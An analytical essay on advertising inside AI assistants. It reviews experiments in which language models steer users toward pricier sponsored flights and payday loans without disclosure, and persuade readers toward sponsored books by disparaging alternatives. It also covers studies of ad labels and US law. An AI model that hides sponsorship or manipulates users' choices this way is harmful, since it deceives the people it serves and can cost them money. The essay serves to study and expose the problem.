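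In the other test, the users were short of money and the sponsors were Advance America and SpeedyCash, which make payday loans. These are small, expensive, short-term loans that often trap borrowers in repeated debt. One user had rent due within days, another needed insulin for a younger brother, and a third needed a laptop for school. Nine of the ten models that Wu and colleagues report for this test recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, including GPT-5.1 at 71%. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100% with little or no reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in 0% of replies without reasoning and 1% with it.

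### Repeating the experiments

Maier and colleagues reran all of these experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten models that anyone can download. Working only from the published description, they made three errors that produced no warning and changed the measured rates by tens of percentage points.

The first error concerned the judge, the model that classifies each reply. It was limited to 64 tokens, and a judge that reasons first used them all before giving a verdict. The software recorded these blanks as "unclear", and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when the original results suggested about 65%. The second error was that some models' answers arrived in a data field meant for reasoning, so the software stored an empty reply. The third error was that the judge could read the model's private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring" because the system prompt had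 used it. The judge counted this as disclosure to the customer, so the measured rate of undisclosed sponsorship was 3% when it should have been about 96%.

After the corrections, the ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with individual rates from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. These results confirm that the behaviour is widespread, but only three of the twelve models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, compared with Wu's 18 of 23. The measured rate also depends heavily on the judge. On the same replies from the ten models, GPT-4o counted 47% as sponsored recommendations, while two other judges counted 65% and 71%.

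One of the matches Maier and colleagues report, between their baseline *α* of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 and Wu's 0.86, seems to compare numbers on different scales. The 0.81 is in log-odds, the scale inside σ, and corresponds to a probability of about 69%. Wu's baselines appear to be probabilities already, since Claude 4.5 Opus has a baseline of 0 in a test where it never chose the sponsor. If so, the gap is about 17 percentage points rather than 5.

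### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tried four short additions to the customer's message. In the best one, the customer asked the assistant to list all the flights in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable flight.

| Addition to the customer's message | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
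| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most effective request asks for a table and tells the model to pick the cheapest flight. The second instruction did nearly as well on its own, and nobody tested the table alone. A customer who cares about more than price, as the student with her laptop surely does, can still ask for a table, but the 1.0% result may not carry over to her. She also has to suspect a sponsor or be in the habit of asking, and most people won't do either.

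The request works on flights because the model already has the cheaper option, and a table makes the price difference hard to miss. But in the payday-loan task, the system prompt supplies two lenders and no alternatives, so a neutral table might only help the user choose between two bad loans. Somebody whose rent is due on Friday is also unlikely to shop around, and the harm begins when they take the advice. Maier and colleagues didn't try their requests on this task. They conclude that the only protection here is safety training by developers.

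The researchers counted 958 of 1,000 replies from the downloadable models as promoting a payday lender, along with all 200 from the OpenAI models. They counted by keyword, so a reply that warned against payday loans would also have been included. They read 30 random replies and put the overcount below 2%, but that sample is too small to establish this. Even if all 30 were classified correctly, the true error rate could be close to 10%.

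### Following the operator's orders

One defence of these models is that they only did what the booking site asked. An employee whose manager wants to sell the house brand will usually recommend it, and few people would call that a scandal. Companies need models that follow reasonable instructions even when the instructions come without reasons.

Wu and colleagues answer that their prompts encouraged sponsored recommendations without requiring them, so each model's rate reflects how it weighs the customer's interests against the company's by default. This is only partly convincing, because one of the three prompt wordings instructed the model to try to guide customers towards the sponsors. In the trials without reasoning, the prompt also instructed the model to add nothing to its suggestion, which left no room for a disclosure or a second option. Obedience to the prompt therefore explains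 much of why models recommended the more expensive flight.

It doesn't explain why models kept quiet about sponsorship in the booking experiment, since no prompt asked for secrecy. It also doesn't explain the loan recommendations. The instruction there applied only when a sponsor was necessary for the user's benefit, and a model that recommends a payday lender to someone who has just gambled away their savings has gone beyond it. Claude 4.5 Opus had the same instruction and almost never recommended the lender.

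Changing the instructions had mixed results. When Wu and colleagues added a line telling models to act only in the customer's best interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time, and the researchers don't explain why. In Maier's version, a similar line lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. An operator therefore can't assume that telling a model to put customers first will cancel an instruction to favour a sponsor.

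### Developers' rules on sponsors

OpenAI's rules are stricter for its own products than for its customers'. In its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT, and to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than revenue. It encourages outside developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that explicit instructions can override.

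Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that the February 2025 version of the spec bars developers from having an assistant pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. Under this rule, a booking site could presumably run an openly promotional assistant, but it could not present the sponsor's flight as an impartial choice.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to guide Claude's training, lets operators (the businesses that build on Claude) restrict and adjust what Claude does. Claude should follow even unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. But operators may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should not deceive users or withhold information in ways that damage their interests, or help to break consumer protection law. Steering a customer to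 a ticket that costs at least $501 more, without disclosing the sponsorship, seems to violate this standard. If so, Claude 4.5 Opus met the standard on payday loans and usually failed it on disclosure. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

### Newer models

The assistants that most people use in late 2026 run on later models than these, so the percentages for GPT-5.1 or Claude 4.5 Opus may not apply to them. Even the older results for the leading commercial models rest on one study, because Maier and colleagues could not get access to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5 Mini and chose not to test Claude, Gemini or Grok. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites a later paper on sponsorship bias in AI agents, *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* by Wadi and Ma.

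The newest models with published rates on the flight test are Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, and Qwen3.6-35B, released in April. Both are small, downloadable models tested in Maier's study. Qwen3.5-9B recommended the sponsored flight 81% of the time and Qwen3.6-35B 73%, the two highest rates among the twelve models. Both rates fell to zero when the prompt included the request for a table and the cheapest flight.

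## What blending does to people's choices

Models often follow a sponsor's instructions, but the harm depends on how often people act on what they read. The usual worry is that people trust whatever appears in an assistant's answer because they trust the assistant, so "a student favourite" would do more to sell the Larkfield 14 in the assistant's voice than on the shop's own page.

Psychology gives some grounds for the worry, because people judge a claim partly by who makes it and give most weight to sources that seem both knowledgeable and disinterested. An assistant can easily seem both. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) studied a product-advice chatbot with only seven participants. One participant called its answers "transparent and fair" and saw no "agenda or narrative" in them, but two others wondered whether a commercial version would steer them towards more expensive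 products.

People also confuse their sources. They may remember a claim long after forgetting where they read it, and readers of a blended ad never learn where the claim came from. Finally, people tend to discount a sales pitch only when they recognise it as one. Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2023), in *Commercialized Generative AI*, cite a study in which fewer than 2% of German searchers could reliably tell ads from ordinary search results, and others in which about 90% of consumers could not tell native ads (ads styled like the articles around them) from unpaid content.

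For these reasons, an ad should sell better in the assistant's voice. But a rise in sales wouldn't prove that the voice caused it, because language models are also good at selling. A lively argument for a laptop, fitted to the student's needs, might persuade her no matter who presented it.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

The best evidence comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers in January and February 2026. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. An earlier proof of concept, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), had shown that a GPT-4 shopping assistant could push people towards one product without their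 noticing. Salvi and colleagues wanted a setting closer to a real shop.

Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, averaging $7.40, and picked one to receive afterwards. Software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Nobody had paid for these placements, and on average the marked books suited the participants no better than the rest.

One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to an assistant that ran on Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The assistant found five books at a time and showed them in a row, usually with the sponsored one first. In the chat-placement group, every book kept its original catalogue description. In the other three, the model wrote the descriptions and was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of these three groups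 also saw "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In another, the model was also told to hide what it was doing.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Points above chance (20%) | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 2.4 | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 6.8 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 41.2 | 22.3% | 17.9% |
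| Chat, persuasion with labels and warning | 55.5% | 35.5 | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 20.7 | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Random sponsorship makes influence easy to measure. If promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The second column of figures therefore essentially measures influence as Qiu and Mei define it, applied to the customer's choice.

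Moving the placement from a search page into a chat made little difference. The gap of 4.4 percentage points could easily be chance, although the data are also compatible with a gap of up to 12.7. This suggests that people don't automatically trust everything that appears near an assistant's words. When the model argued for the sponsored book, the rate rose by another 34.4 points. The five models didn't differ significantly from one another, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually persuasive model.

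### How the models persuaded

Salvi and colleagues used three newer models to classify every book description in the persuasion conditions, counting a sales technique as present only when all three agreed. In the plain persuasion condition, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. Descriptions of sponsored books were also more likely to link the book to the reader's stated tastes (by 65 points) and to make plausible claims about its reception that could not be confirmed from the catalogue (by 43 points). Outright falsehoods were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

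They also described the unsponsored books less favorably. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for those books, and flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more common. Sponsored books got 67 more words each. In the laptop case, the assistant might give the Larkfield 14 a paragraph about student life and dismiss its rival with "a decent budget option, though some may find it heavy" (an invented example). A fact-checker would find nothing false in that sentence.

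Disparaging the alternatives seems to have worked. In conversations where the model hedged about all the other books but never about the sponsored one, people chose the sponsored book about 21 points more often than in conversations where it hedged equally, after adjusting for the other techniques. The difference was 19 points for perfunctory descriptions and 12 for personal appeals. The paper concludes that the models influenced people more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsor. That goes a little beyond the data, because almost every sponsored book received lavish praise, which left hardly any conversations without it for comparison. The models also chose their own techniques, and they may have replied differently to customers who were already leaning towards the sponsored book.

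### Labels and concealment

Labels and a warning lowered the rate of sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from a reduction of 15 points to an increase of 4. The two groups were also in separate experiments, run about three weeks apart. The labels and warning didn't cancel the persuasion, though they may have helped somewhat.

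The result doesn't fit well with the simplest account of borrowed credibility, in which people chose sponsored books because they believed the chatbot was impartial. If that were so, labelling the books as sponsored should have made people much less likely to choose them. Perhaps people didn't connect the label with the advice. Salvi and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that the label identified the product as sponsored but didn't help people recognise the model's arguments as persuasion. In some conversations, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Or perhaps people understood the label and still liked the sound of the book. To separate the effect of the chatbot's credibility from that of its sales talk, researchers would have to give some participants the same sales talk under the publisher's name, which this experiment did not do.

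Warnings can work in other settings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation made people harder to sway on political topics. People may have more reason to use a warning when they are defending an existing belief than when they are choosing between five unfamiliar novels.

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who said yes identified the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. In the plain persuasion group, only 22.3% reported bias, but their picks were about 80% correct, which gives the 17.9% in the table. In the search group, the picks were only 24% correct, little better than guessing.

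The 35.1% may understate how many people in the labelled group knew which books were sponsored. Someone who had read "Sponsored" beside a book might reasonably say, when asked, that they had noticed no bias, since the shop had disclosed the promotion.

Concealing the persuasion made it weaker as well as harder to notice. When the researchers told the model to be subtle and to keep its descriptions similar in length, the gap in perfunctory descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and influence fell by about half, from 41 points to 21. (According to the paper's discussion, even concealed persuasion doubled the rate for placement alone, but its rate of 40.7% is 1.8 times the search figure and 1.5 times the chat figure.) A dishonest seller would therefore have to give up some sales to avoid notice. The remaining 21 points are still a large effect, and the share of people who reported bias was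 statistically indistinguishable from the share in the placement groups.

### The book or a dollar

People might pick a book to please a chatbot without wanting it. To check, the researchers let each participant keep the book or take a $1 bonus instead. In a pilot with a $2 bonus, almost everyone took the money. At $1, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Participants the model had pushed towards a book valued it about as much as those who chose with less interference.

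Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of "genuine conviction". That seems too strong, since more than 60% of the people in the persuasion groups preferred a dollar to a book that would typically cost about seven. The measure shows that persuasion didn't leave people noticeably unhappier with their choice, but it can't show that they chose the book they would have liked best.

The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and again offered the choice between the book and cash. The share keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, 3.2 in the chat-placement group and about 5 in each persuasion group. In the plain persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the cash, while 5 switched the other way. These figures include people who had picked an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider,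 so the fall among those who picked a sponsored one may be larger.

The labelled group changed its mind as much as the others (5.0 points), although it had known about the promotion from the start. Being told by researchers that the chatbot had been trying to manipulate them apparently affected people more than the label had. Similarly, participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) rated a model's advice as less accurate and less helpful after a debriefing about manipulation, and intended to rely on it less. The paper on books suggests that trust built in conversation may be uniquely fragile once people learn of a commercial motive. The contrast between search and persuasion gives this some support, but the 2-point gap between search and chat placement is small enough to be due to chance.

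### Ads inside ordinary answers

The book experiment used a shopping assistant, whose users expect to see products. Most questions to an assistant aren't requests to buy anything, and an ad may stand out more in the answers to those questions.

In their 2023 pilot, Zelch and colleagues asked GPT-4 and You Chat, an early search assistant, to work brands into existing texts. Three annotators rated how unobtrusive the results were, from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). A paragraph about the 2018 Turkish election that ended by praising Samsung devices for keeping people informed scored 1, which was among the best results for that topic. A cake recipe that included a tablespoon of Nescafé scored 2.

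In their larger follow-up, *A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR* (2024), Zelch, Hagen and Potthast showed 175 people a set of 100 answers with ads blended in. Participants rated each answer, with the option to comment, then rated it again after learning that it contained advertising. Before the disclosure, 60 of the 175 had mentioned the ads in a comment. Others may have noticed and said nothing, since the researchers hadn't yet asked about ads. One participant said afterwards that they had missed the ads "until it was pointed out". AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes a 179-person experiment in which Tang and colleagues also found that people often miss such ads.

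Learning about the ads hardly changed participants' ratings. On a six-point scale, GPT-4's answers to general queries fell from 5.0 to 4.9 for informativeness and from 5.2 to 5.1 for coherence. Zelch and colleagues conclude that blended ads don't make answers less informative. But participants never rated versions without ads, so the comparison can't show how the ads affected the text.

Readers disagreed about what counts as an ad. One thought Maggi seasoning belonged in a recipe because the dish needed it, while another thought it was unnecessary and called it an obvious advert. They disagreed less when an answer named many brands. An answer on how to organise a dinner party named about a dozen, and a participant wrote, before any disclosure, "Would not trust as obviously paid sponsorship and not impartial advice".

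In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people would rather see an ad in an answer. They matched each of 258 conversations with an ad and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Annotators compared the versions in pairs for naturalness, visibility, trust and other qualities, once with the ad labelled as sponsored and once without the label. For trust, they chose the version that felt more trustworthy and less manipulative. The researchers used more than 18,000 judgements to calculate a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so each would be 0.25 if people had no preference. The ratio of two scores gives the odds that people prefer one position to the other, ignoring ties and the order in which the versions appeared.

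| Position of the ad | Easy to notice, no label | Trust, no label | Easy to notice, labelled | Trust, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.802 | 0.117 | 0.605 | 0.162 |
| Early in the answer | 0.046 | 0.230 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| Late in the answer | 0.017 | 0.374 | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| After the answer | 0.136 | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.432 |

People trusted unlabelled ads most, and found them most natural, when the ads appeared inside the answer near its end, where they were also hardest to notice. When ads were labelled, people trusted them most after the answer, where a separate ad would go. A platform that chose ad positions by asking users what felt trustworthy would therefore hide unlabelled ads in the text but place labelled ones after it.

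These are opinions about layouts from people who knew they were looking at ads. The annotators bought nothing, and every version contained ads. The number of annotators is unclear, since the paper mentions recruiting 12 but profiles 32 for the labelled ads and 30 for the unlabelled ones.

### From e-books to laptops

Participants had little to lose in choosing a free novel. The books came from lists of readers' favourites, so even the wrong one was probably a decent read. The researchers had also asked everyone not to look the books up elsewhere. The student has $500 to lose and can check a laptop's weight and memory in a minute, so she might be harder to sway. But she might know less about laptops than a keen reader knows about novels, and nobody has yet run this experiment on electronics, insurance or loans.

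The study also covered only a single session of about 11 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. The student could become more trusting after months of good advice, or warier after a few bad purchases.

The experiment differs from current products most in its prompt, which told the model to "strongly nudge" people towards sponsored books and to think carefully about which strategies work. No major provider admits to giving its assistant such instructions, and the sponsor-favouring instructions in Wu's flight experiments were milder. The 61.2% is best read as a measure of how well these models can persuade when a company instructs them to. However, real advertisers would match products to customers, which might make persuasion more effective than in the experiment, where sponsors were drawn at random.

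Of the five conditions, chat placement is the closest to ChatGPT's standard ad card, because the advertiser's material sits beside the model's words and the model doesn't argue for it. The small effect there is a point in favour of separate ads. OpenAI's Sponsored Agents look more like the labelled persuasion group, since a user talks to a labelled agent that speaks for a seller. The match isn't exact, because a Larkfield agent wouldn't be choosing between five makers' laptops for the student, and she would have clicked on an ad to reach it. But the 55.5% is a reason to doubt that a label alone would make her resist what the agent tells her.

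### When an ad helps

Advertisers and platforms can reply that a relevant ad is useful, and that none of this shows anyone was harmed. Participants in every chat group rated the overall experience higher than the search group did (4.2 out of 5 with plain persuasion, against 3.8), and were about as confident as the search group that their book suited them. Some of Zelch's participants did not object to ads that were relevant or disclosed. By contrast, 65% of the 48 people surveyed in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* called ads in a model's responses unacceptable, and only 4% called them acceptable. But people often dislike the idea of advertising and still use the information in ads.

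Satisfaction is a poor test of whether an ad helped, though. In the book experiment, sponsorship was assigned at random, so the model's extra praise for a sponsored book was no guide to whether the reader would enjoy it. People followed the praise anyway and were just as pleased with the result, but they couldn't know what the other four books would have been like.

An ad helps the student if it leads her to a better or cheaper laptop than the organic answer would have. For example, it could tell her about a discount or a new model that the search had missed. It can do this without making the other laptops sound dull, which was one of the techniques most closely associated with success in the book experiment. There is little evidence on what people end up with, and it is not encouraging. ProMarket describes an experiment in which people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice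 tended to spend more without getting better products.

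## Whether labels tell people what is paid for

A sponsored label is a visible or spoken notice that an item is paid for. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that labels and a warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. That result doesn't show why the labels failed, and the remedy depends on the reason. For example, a bigger label won't help readers who see it but misunderstand it.

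According to the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), a staff summary of a workshop, a good disclosure contains the essential information, and people notice it, understand it and can use it in a decision. For an assistant's answer, someone first has to add the label. The student then has to notice it, understand that it means payment, connect it with the words that the payment influenced, and take it into account when she chooses a laptop. If only half the readers who reached each of these four steps completed it, about 6% would use the label.

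### Missing labels

Many people who earn money from recommendations don't say so. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) reports a 2018 finding by Mathur and colleagues that only about 10% of affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest carried any disclosure. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU finding that 20% of influencers systematically disclose their commercial content.

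A platform that sells an ad knows who paid and can label the ad automatically, but retrieved pages are harder to label. If a magazine doesn't disclose its affiliate links, an assistant that summarises its laptop ranking has no disclosure to pass on. Software can often find the links anyway, because their addresses usually contain a code that the shop uses to credit whoever sent the customer. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes that assistants add a notice to the answer when they find these codes or the tags that some sites attach to sponsored links. This would miss payments that leave no trace on the page, such as a free laptop for the reviewer.

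### Labels that people miss

Much of the research on noticing labels concerns native ads on news sites. Wojdynski and Evans ran two experiments on the wording and position of the label in *Going Native* (2015). In the first, participants saw an ordinary story and a native ad, which came in 12 versions with different labels. Only 17 of 242 people recognised it as an ad, according to BrandKnew's *Consumers Can’t Tell Native Ads From Editorial Content*. The second experiment tracked readers' eye movements. Netimperative reports that 40% of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, where publishers usually put it, compared with 60% when it was at the bottom and 90% when it was in an outlined box in the middle of the story.

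A larger study had a similar result. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition*, showed a representative sample of 800 American adults an article about mobile banking. Most were shown a version that was a native ad paid for by Bank of America. Its label read "partner content", "sponsored content" or "paid advertisement from" the bank, in either small pale grey type or large type on a red background. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as an ad, although better-designed labels helped.

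Asking people whether they read a label is a poor way to find out. At the FTC's workshop, Mariea Grubbs Hoy described a study of a medicine ad in which 80% of participants said they had read at least half of the risk warning, but eye tracking showed that most had not read it.

Platforms can also make a label less noticeable over time. In October 2010, Google's search ads had a tinted background and the words "Sponsored links". Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, measured the label's capital S at 8 pixels tall, compared with 12 for a capital letter in an ad's title. The next month Google changed the wording to "Ads", and the label shrank from 616 square pixels to 160. In June 2013, the FTC told search engines that they had become worse at setting ads apart and suggested stronger shading, a border or both. About two years later, Search Engine Land's *Ad Demarcations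 In Search Engine Results Have Become More Muted* found that the shading was almost gone. Google was using a yellow "Ad" icon, which it later replaced with a small bold "Ad". Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* mentions this history and describes ChatGPT's ads, which have a grey background and the word "Sponsored", as barely distinguished from the answer.

### "Sponsored" in the corner of a chat

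*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a label on ads blended into a chatbot's answers. The researchers built the chatbot to look like ChatGPT. Its software identified the topic of each conversation, built a profile of the user and randomly picked one of ten products for that topic. The model then worked the product into its answers wherever it was even remotely relevant.

The 179 participants, all in the United States, thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. For about half an hour they did set tasks, such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, and then chatted freely. The researchers divided them into six groups of about 30. Two groups saw no ads, two saw unlabelled ads and two saw labelled ads. In each pair, one group used GPT-4o and the other used the older GPT-3.5. The label was a blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of every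 answer that contained an ad. Clicking it opened a window that named the advertised products and explained why the user was seeing them.

About half the people in the labelled groups missed the link. The paper's introduction puts this differently, stating that 49.15% of participants "did not notice any ads" even with a disclosure. But its detailed results count 29 people who neither noticed nor clicked the label, and 29 out of 59 is 49.15%, so the figure almost certainly refers to the label. (The two groups had 58 members. In their slides, Tang, Sun and colleagues, in *Ads That Talk Back*, say that 51.7% noticed the disclosure, which would be 30 of the 58.)

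People noticed the products far more often than they recognised them as advertising. In the four groups with ads, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers but assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy.

### Labels that people misread

Even people who see the word "sponsored" may not know what it means. Edelman and Gilchrist cite a 2003 study in which one searcher thought it sounded "like charity", and a 2005 survey in which 38% of searchers knew that some results were paid. Of those, 47% (about 18% of all searchers) said they could always tell which results were paid.

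Edelman and Gilchrist tested the wording by giving people a browser window that rewrote the ad labels on live search pages. Participants looked for three websites selling a particular inflatable mattress, then for three treatments for leukaemia. The researchers analysed 449 of the 723 people who finished, leaving out those who had searched elsewhere, seen no ads or clicked on unusually many links.

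| Label | People | Ads clicked per person |
|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored links" | 166 | 2.31 |
| "Ads" | 137 | 1.99 |
| "Paid Advertisement" | 146 | 1.90 |

After adjustment for age, education, income and other differences, "Paid Advertisement" reduced clicks on ads by an estimated 25% compared with "Sponsored links" and 27% compared with "Ads". In the unadjusted averages, the reductions are 18% and 4%. The 27% therefore depends almost entirely on the adjustment, and so does the paper's conclusion that "Ads" was barely clearer than "Sponsored links".

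Participants who saw "Paid Advertisement" were more accurate about how many ads they had clicked, which suggests that they understood the page better. Fewer clicks alone could also mean that a blunt label scares people away from useful ads. The label most affected people without a college degree and people with little internet experience.

Netimperative reports that readers in the native-ad research were seven times more likely to identify an article as paid content when its label read "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it read "brand voice" or "presented by". Other experiments that Amazeen and Wojdynski review found no benefit from clearer wording. One likely reason is that wording can't help people who never look at the label. On this evidence, ChatGPT's "Sponsored" is better than a euphemism but probably not the clearest choice.

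### Which words the label covers

On a search page, a label applies to one link, and everything in that link comes from the advertiser. An ad blended into an assistant's answer has no such boundary. In an invented example, the student reads: "The Larkfield 14 (sponsored) is ideal for student life. The Corvell 13 is a decent alternative, though some may find it heavy." The model left out a third laptop, which was cheaper and had a longer battery life, because Larkfield's maker had paid.

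The label is next to the Larkfield's name, but the payment also produced the phrase "ideal for student life", the faint praise for the Corvell and the omission of the third laptop. A careful reader might discount the first sentence and still take the second as independent advice, although it is part of the same promotion. The omission is worse, because there is no text to label. *Advertising Will Change AI* (2026), an essay from a Canadian law clinic, similarly lists ranking, framing and omission among the forms of influence that don't look like ads.

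A platform can mark exactly which part of an answer is an ad if it inserted the ad after the answer was finished. But if the model received an instruction to favour Larkfield before it started writing, the instruction may have affected every sentence. The only accurate label would then have to cover the whole answer, such as "A sponsor influenced this reply", and the student can't tell from it what to discount.

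Labels also get lost when people reuse the text. In Tang's experiment, the chatbot wrote a participant a cover letter saying that "platforms like Canva" had helped the applicant create classroom materials. A label beside the chat wouldn't appear in the letter, so the head teacher at the school would read an ad for Canva as the applicant's own words.

Finally, the reader needs to be able to act on the information. A searcher who recognises an ad can click the next result. The student can distrust the sentence about the Larkfield, but the answer doesn't give her the unsponsored recommendation it would otherwise have contained, so she has to ask again or look elsewhere.

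### Why a platform might prefer a weak label

The people in Tang's GPT-4o groups rated the chatbot before the survey mentioned advertising. Those who had seen unlabelled ads found it more credible and more helpful than those who had seen none. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, and one thought the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". Yet the ads hadn't improved the answers. When a model judged answers from the smaller GPT-4o-mini in a separate test, the version with ads scored lower in every category.

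The group given labelled ads rated GPT-4o lower on every scale than the group given unlabelled ads, but still higher on credibility and helpfulness than the group given no ads. People given labelled ads were also generally more sceptical in their comments. Ads brought no comparable gain in credibility for GPT-3.5. The groups were small and the result comes from only one of the two models, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

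If it holds, a platform paid to blend ads into its answers has a reason not to label them, since unlabelled ads make the answers seem better sourced and a label would reduce that credibility and perhaps clicks. News publishers have faced the same incentive. Readers who recognised the native ad in Amazeen and Wojdynski's study thought less of the publisher, and the paper cites evidence that some publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers complained that the ads were too recognisable.

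By contrast, in the field experiments reported in *Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, Sahni and Nair found little sign that restaurant ads in mobile search worked by tricking people. Users saw an ad, considered the restaurant and later clicked on its unpaid listing. Sahni and Nair conclude that clear disclosure benefits advertisers and the platform as well as users. However, a diner can judge a restaurant from its own listing, while someone reading an ad blended into an assistant's answer may have only the assistant's description.

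The placement study by Ai and colleagues suggests another way labels might help. The annotators thought they would be most likely to click on an ad after the answer, whether or not the ads were labelled. Labelling also makes people prefer that position, so a platform that has to label its ads has less to gain from blending them into the answer. The clicks were hypothetical, but a strict labelling rule might still protect people mainly by moving ads out of the answer, even if few people read the label.

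### Better labels for answers

One remedy is to mark every sponsored sentence, for instance with a coloured background like the one Google used to put behind ads. Tang and colleagues suggest highlighting the parts of a reply that a sponsor influenced. This is better than a link in the corner because readers see the mark as they read the text. Highlighting suits an ad inserted into a finished answer, but it can't show what the answer leaves out, and if a sponsor has influenced the whole answer, all of it needs highlighting.

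A spoken answer can't set an ad apart with a coloured background, so the notice would have to make clear where the ad begins and ends. Adding speech to a written label may not help. Nathaniel Evans told the FTC's workshop about a study of parents and an advertising game for children, in which written and spoken disclosures together led to worse recognition than the written one alone. He thought the speech might have competed with the sound of the game.

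A label can also give the reason for the selection. "Larkfield's maker paid for this, and we showed it because you mentioned $500" tells the student who paid and why she is seeing the ad. A fuller label could reveal an omission, such as "We compared only laptops from companies that pay us." *Ads for Agents* lists the reason for the selection as one of five elements of disclosure, along with the sponsored label, the advertiser's identity, the commercial relationship and separation from organic results. In its study of ads in tool results, only four ads included at least four of the five. The explanation also has to be visible without a click. Tang's label put it in a pop-up window, which only four people opened by the paper's main count (two according to the slides).

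Many more people, about 18 participants, used the chat itself to ask about the advertising or tell the chatbot to stop, with messages such as "remove the portion about nike, please." Letting users ask the assistant about sponsorship therefore fits how they already behave, but the assistant has to answer truthfully. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise and complained that it had said no. For the model to answer correctly, the provider's software would have to give it a record of who paid for what. Like the request for a neutral table of flights, this remedy helps only people who think to ask.

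*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* recommends a short notice on answers that draw on commercial web pages, with a reminder that a commercial connection doesn't make a claim wrong. The paper also warns against labelling too much. Most rankings of cheap laptops probably contain affiliate links, so a student looking for a laptop might see the notice on every shopping answer and soon stop reading it. The paper therefore proposes showing the notice only when the commercial signals are in pages that the answer used or cited.

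Platforms could test these designs before using them. An American standard for safety symbols, discussed at the FTC's workshop, requires that at least 85% of test participants understand a symbol and no more than 5% dangerously misread it. A regulator could set a similar pass mark for ad labels. The participants would have to be people, because language models are poor substitutes. Ai and colleagues had eight leading models compare the same pairs of answers that human annotators compared, and even the most consistent model changed about a quarter of its verdicts when the two answers switched order.

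I expect none of these remedies to be enough alone for blended ads, because they depend on the platform knowing which words a payment changed.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, an ad is deceptive if its format misleads people about its commercial nature in a way that is likely to affect their decisions. The agency considers the ad's overall impression, and a disclosure has to be clear and prominent enough to correct a misleading one. The principle isn't limited to any medium, so it covers assistants. An unlabelled recommendation that an advertiser paid for would be an obvious target for enforcement, but it would be harder to prove a case against an assistant that gave the advertiser's rival faint praise.

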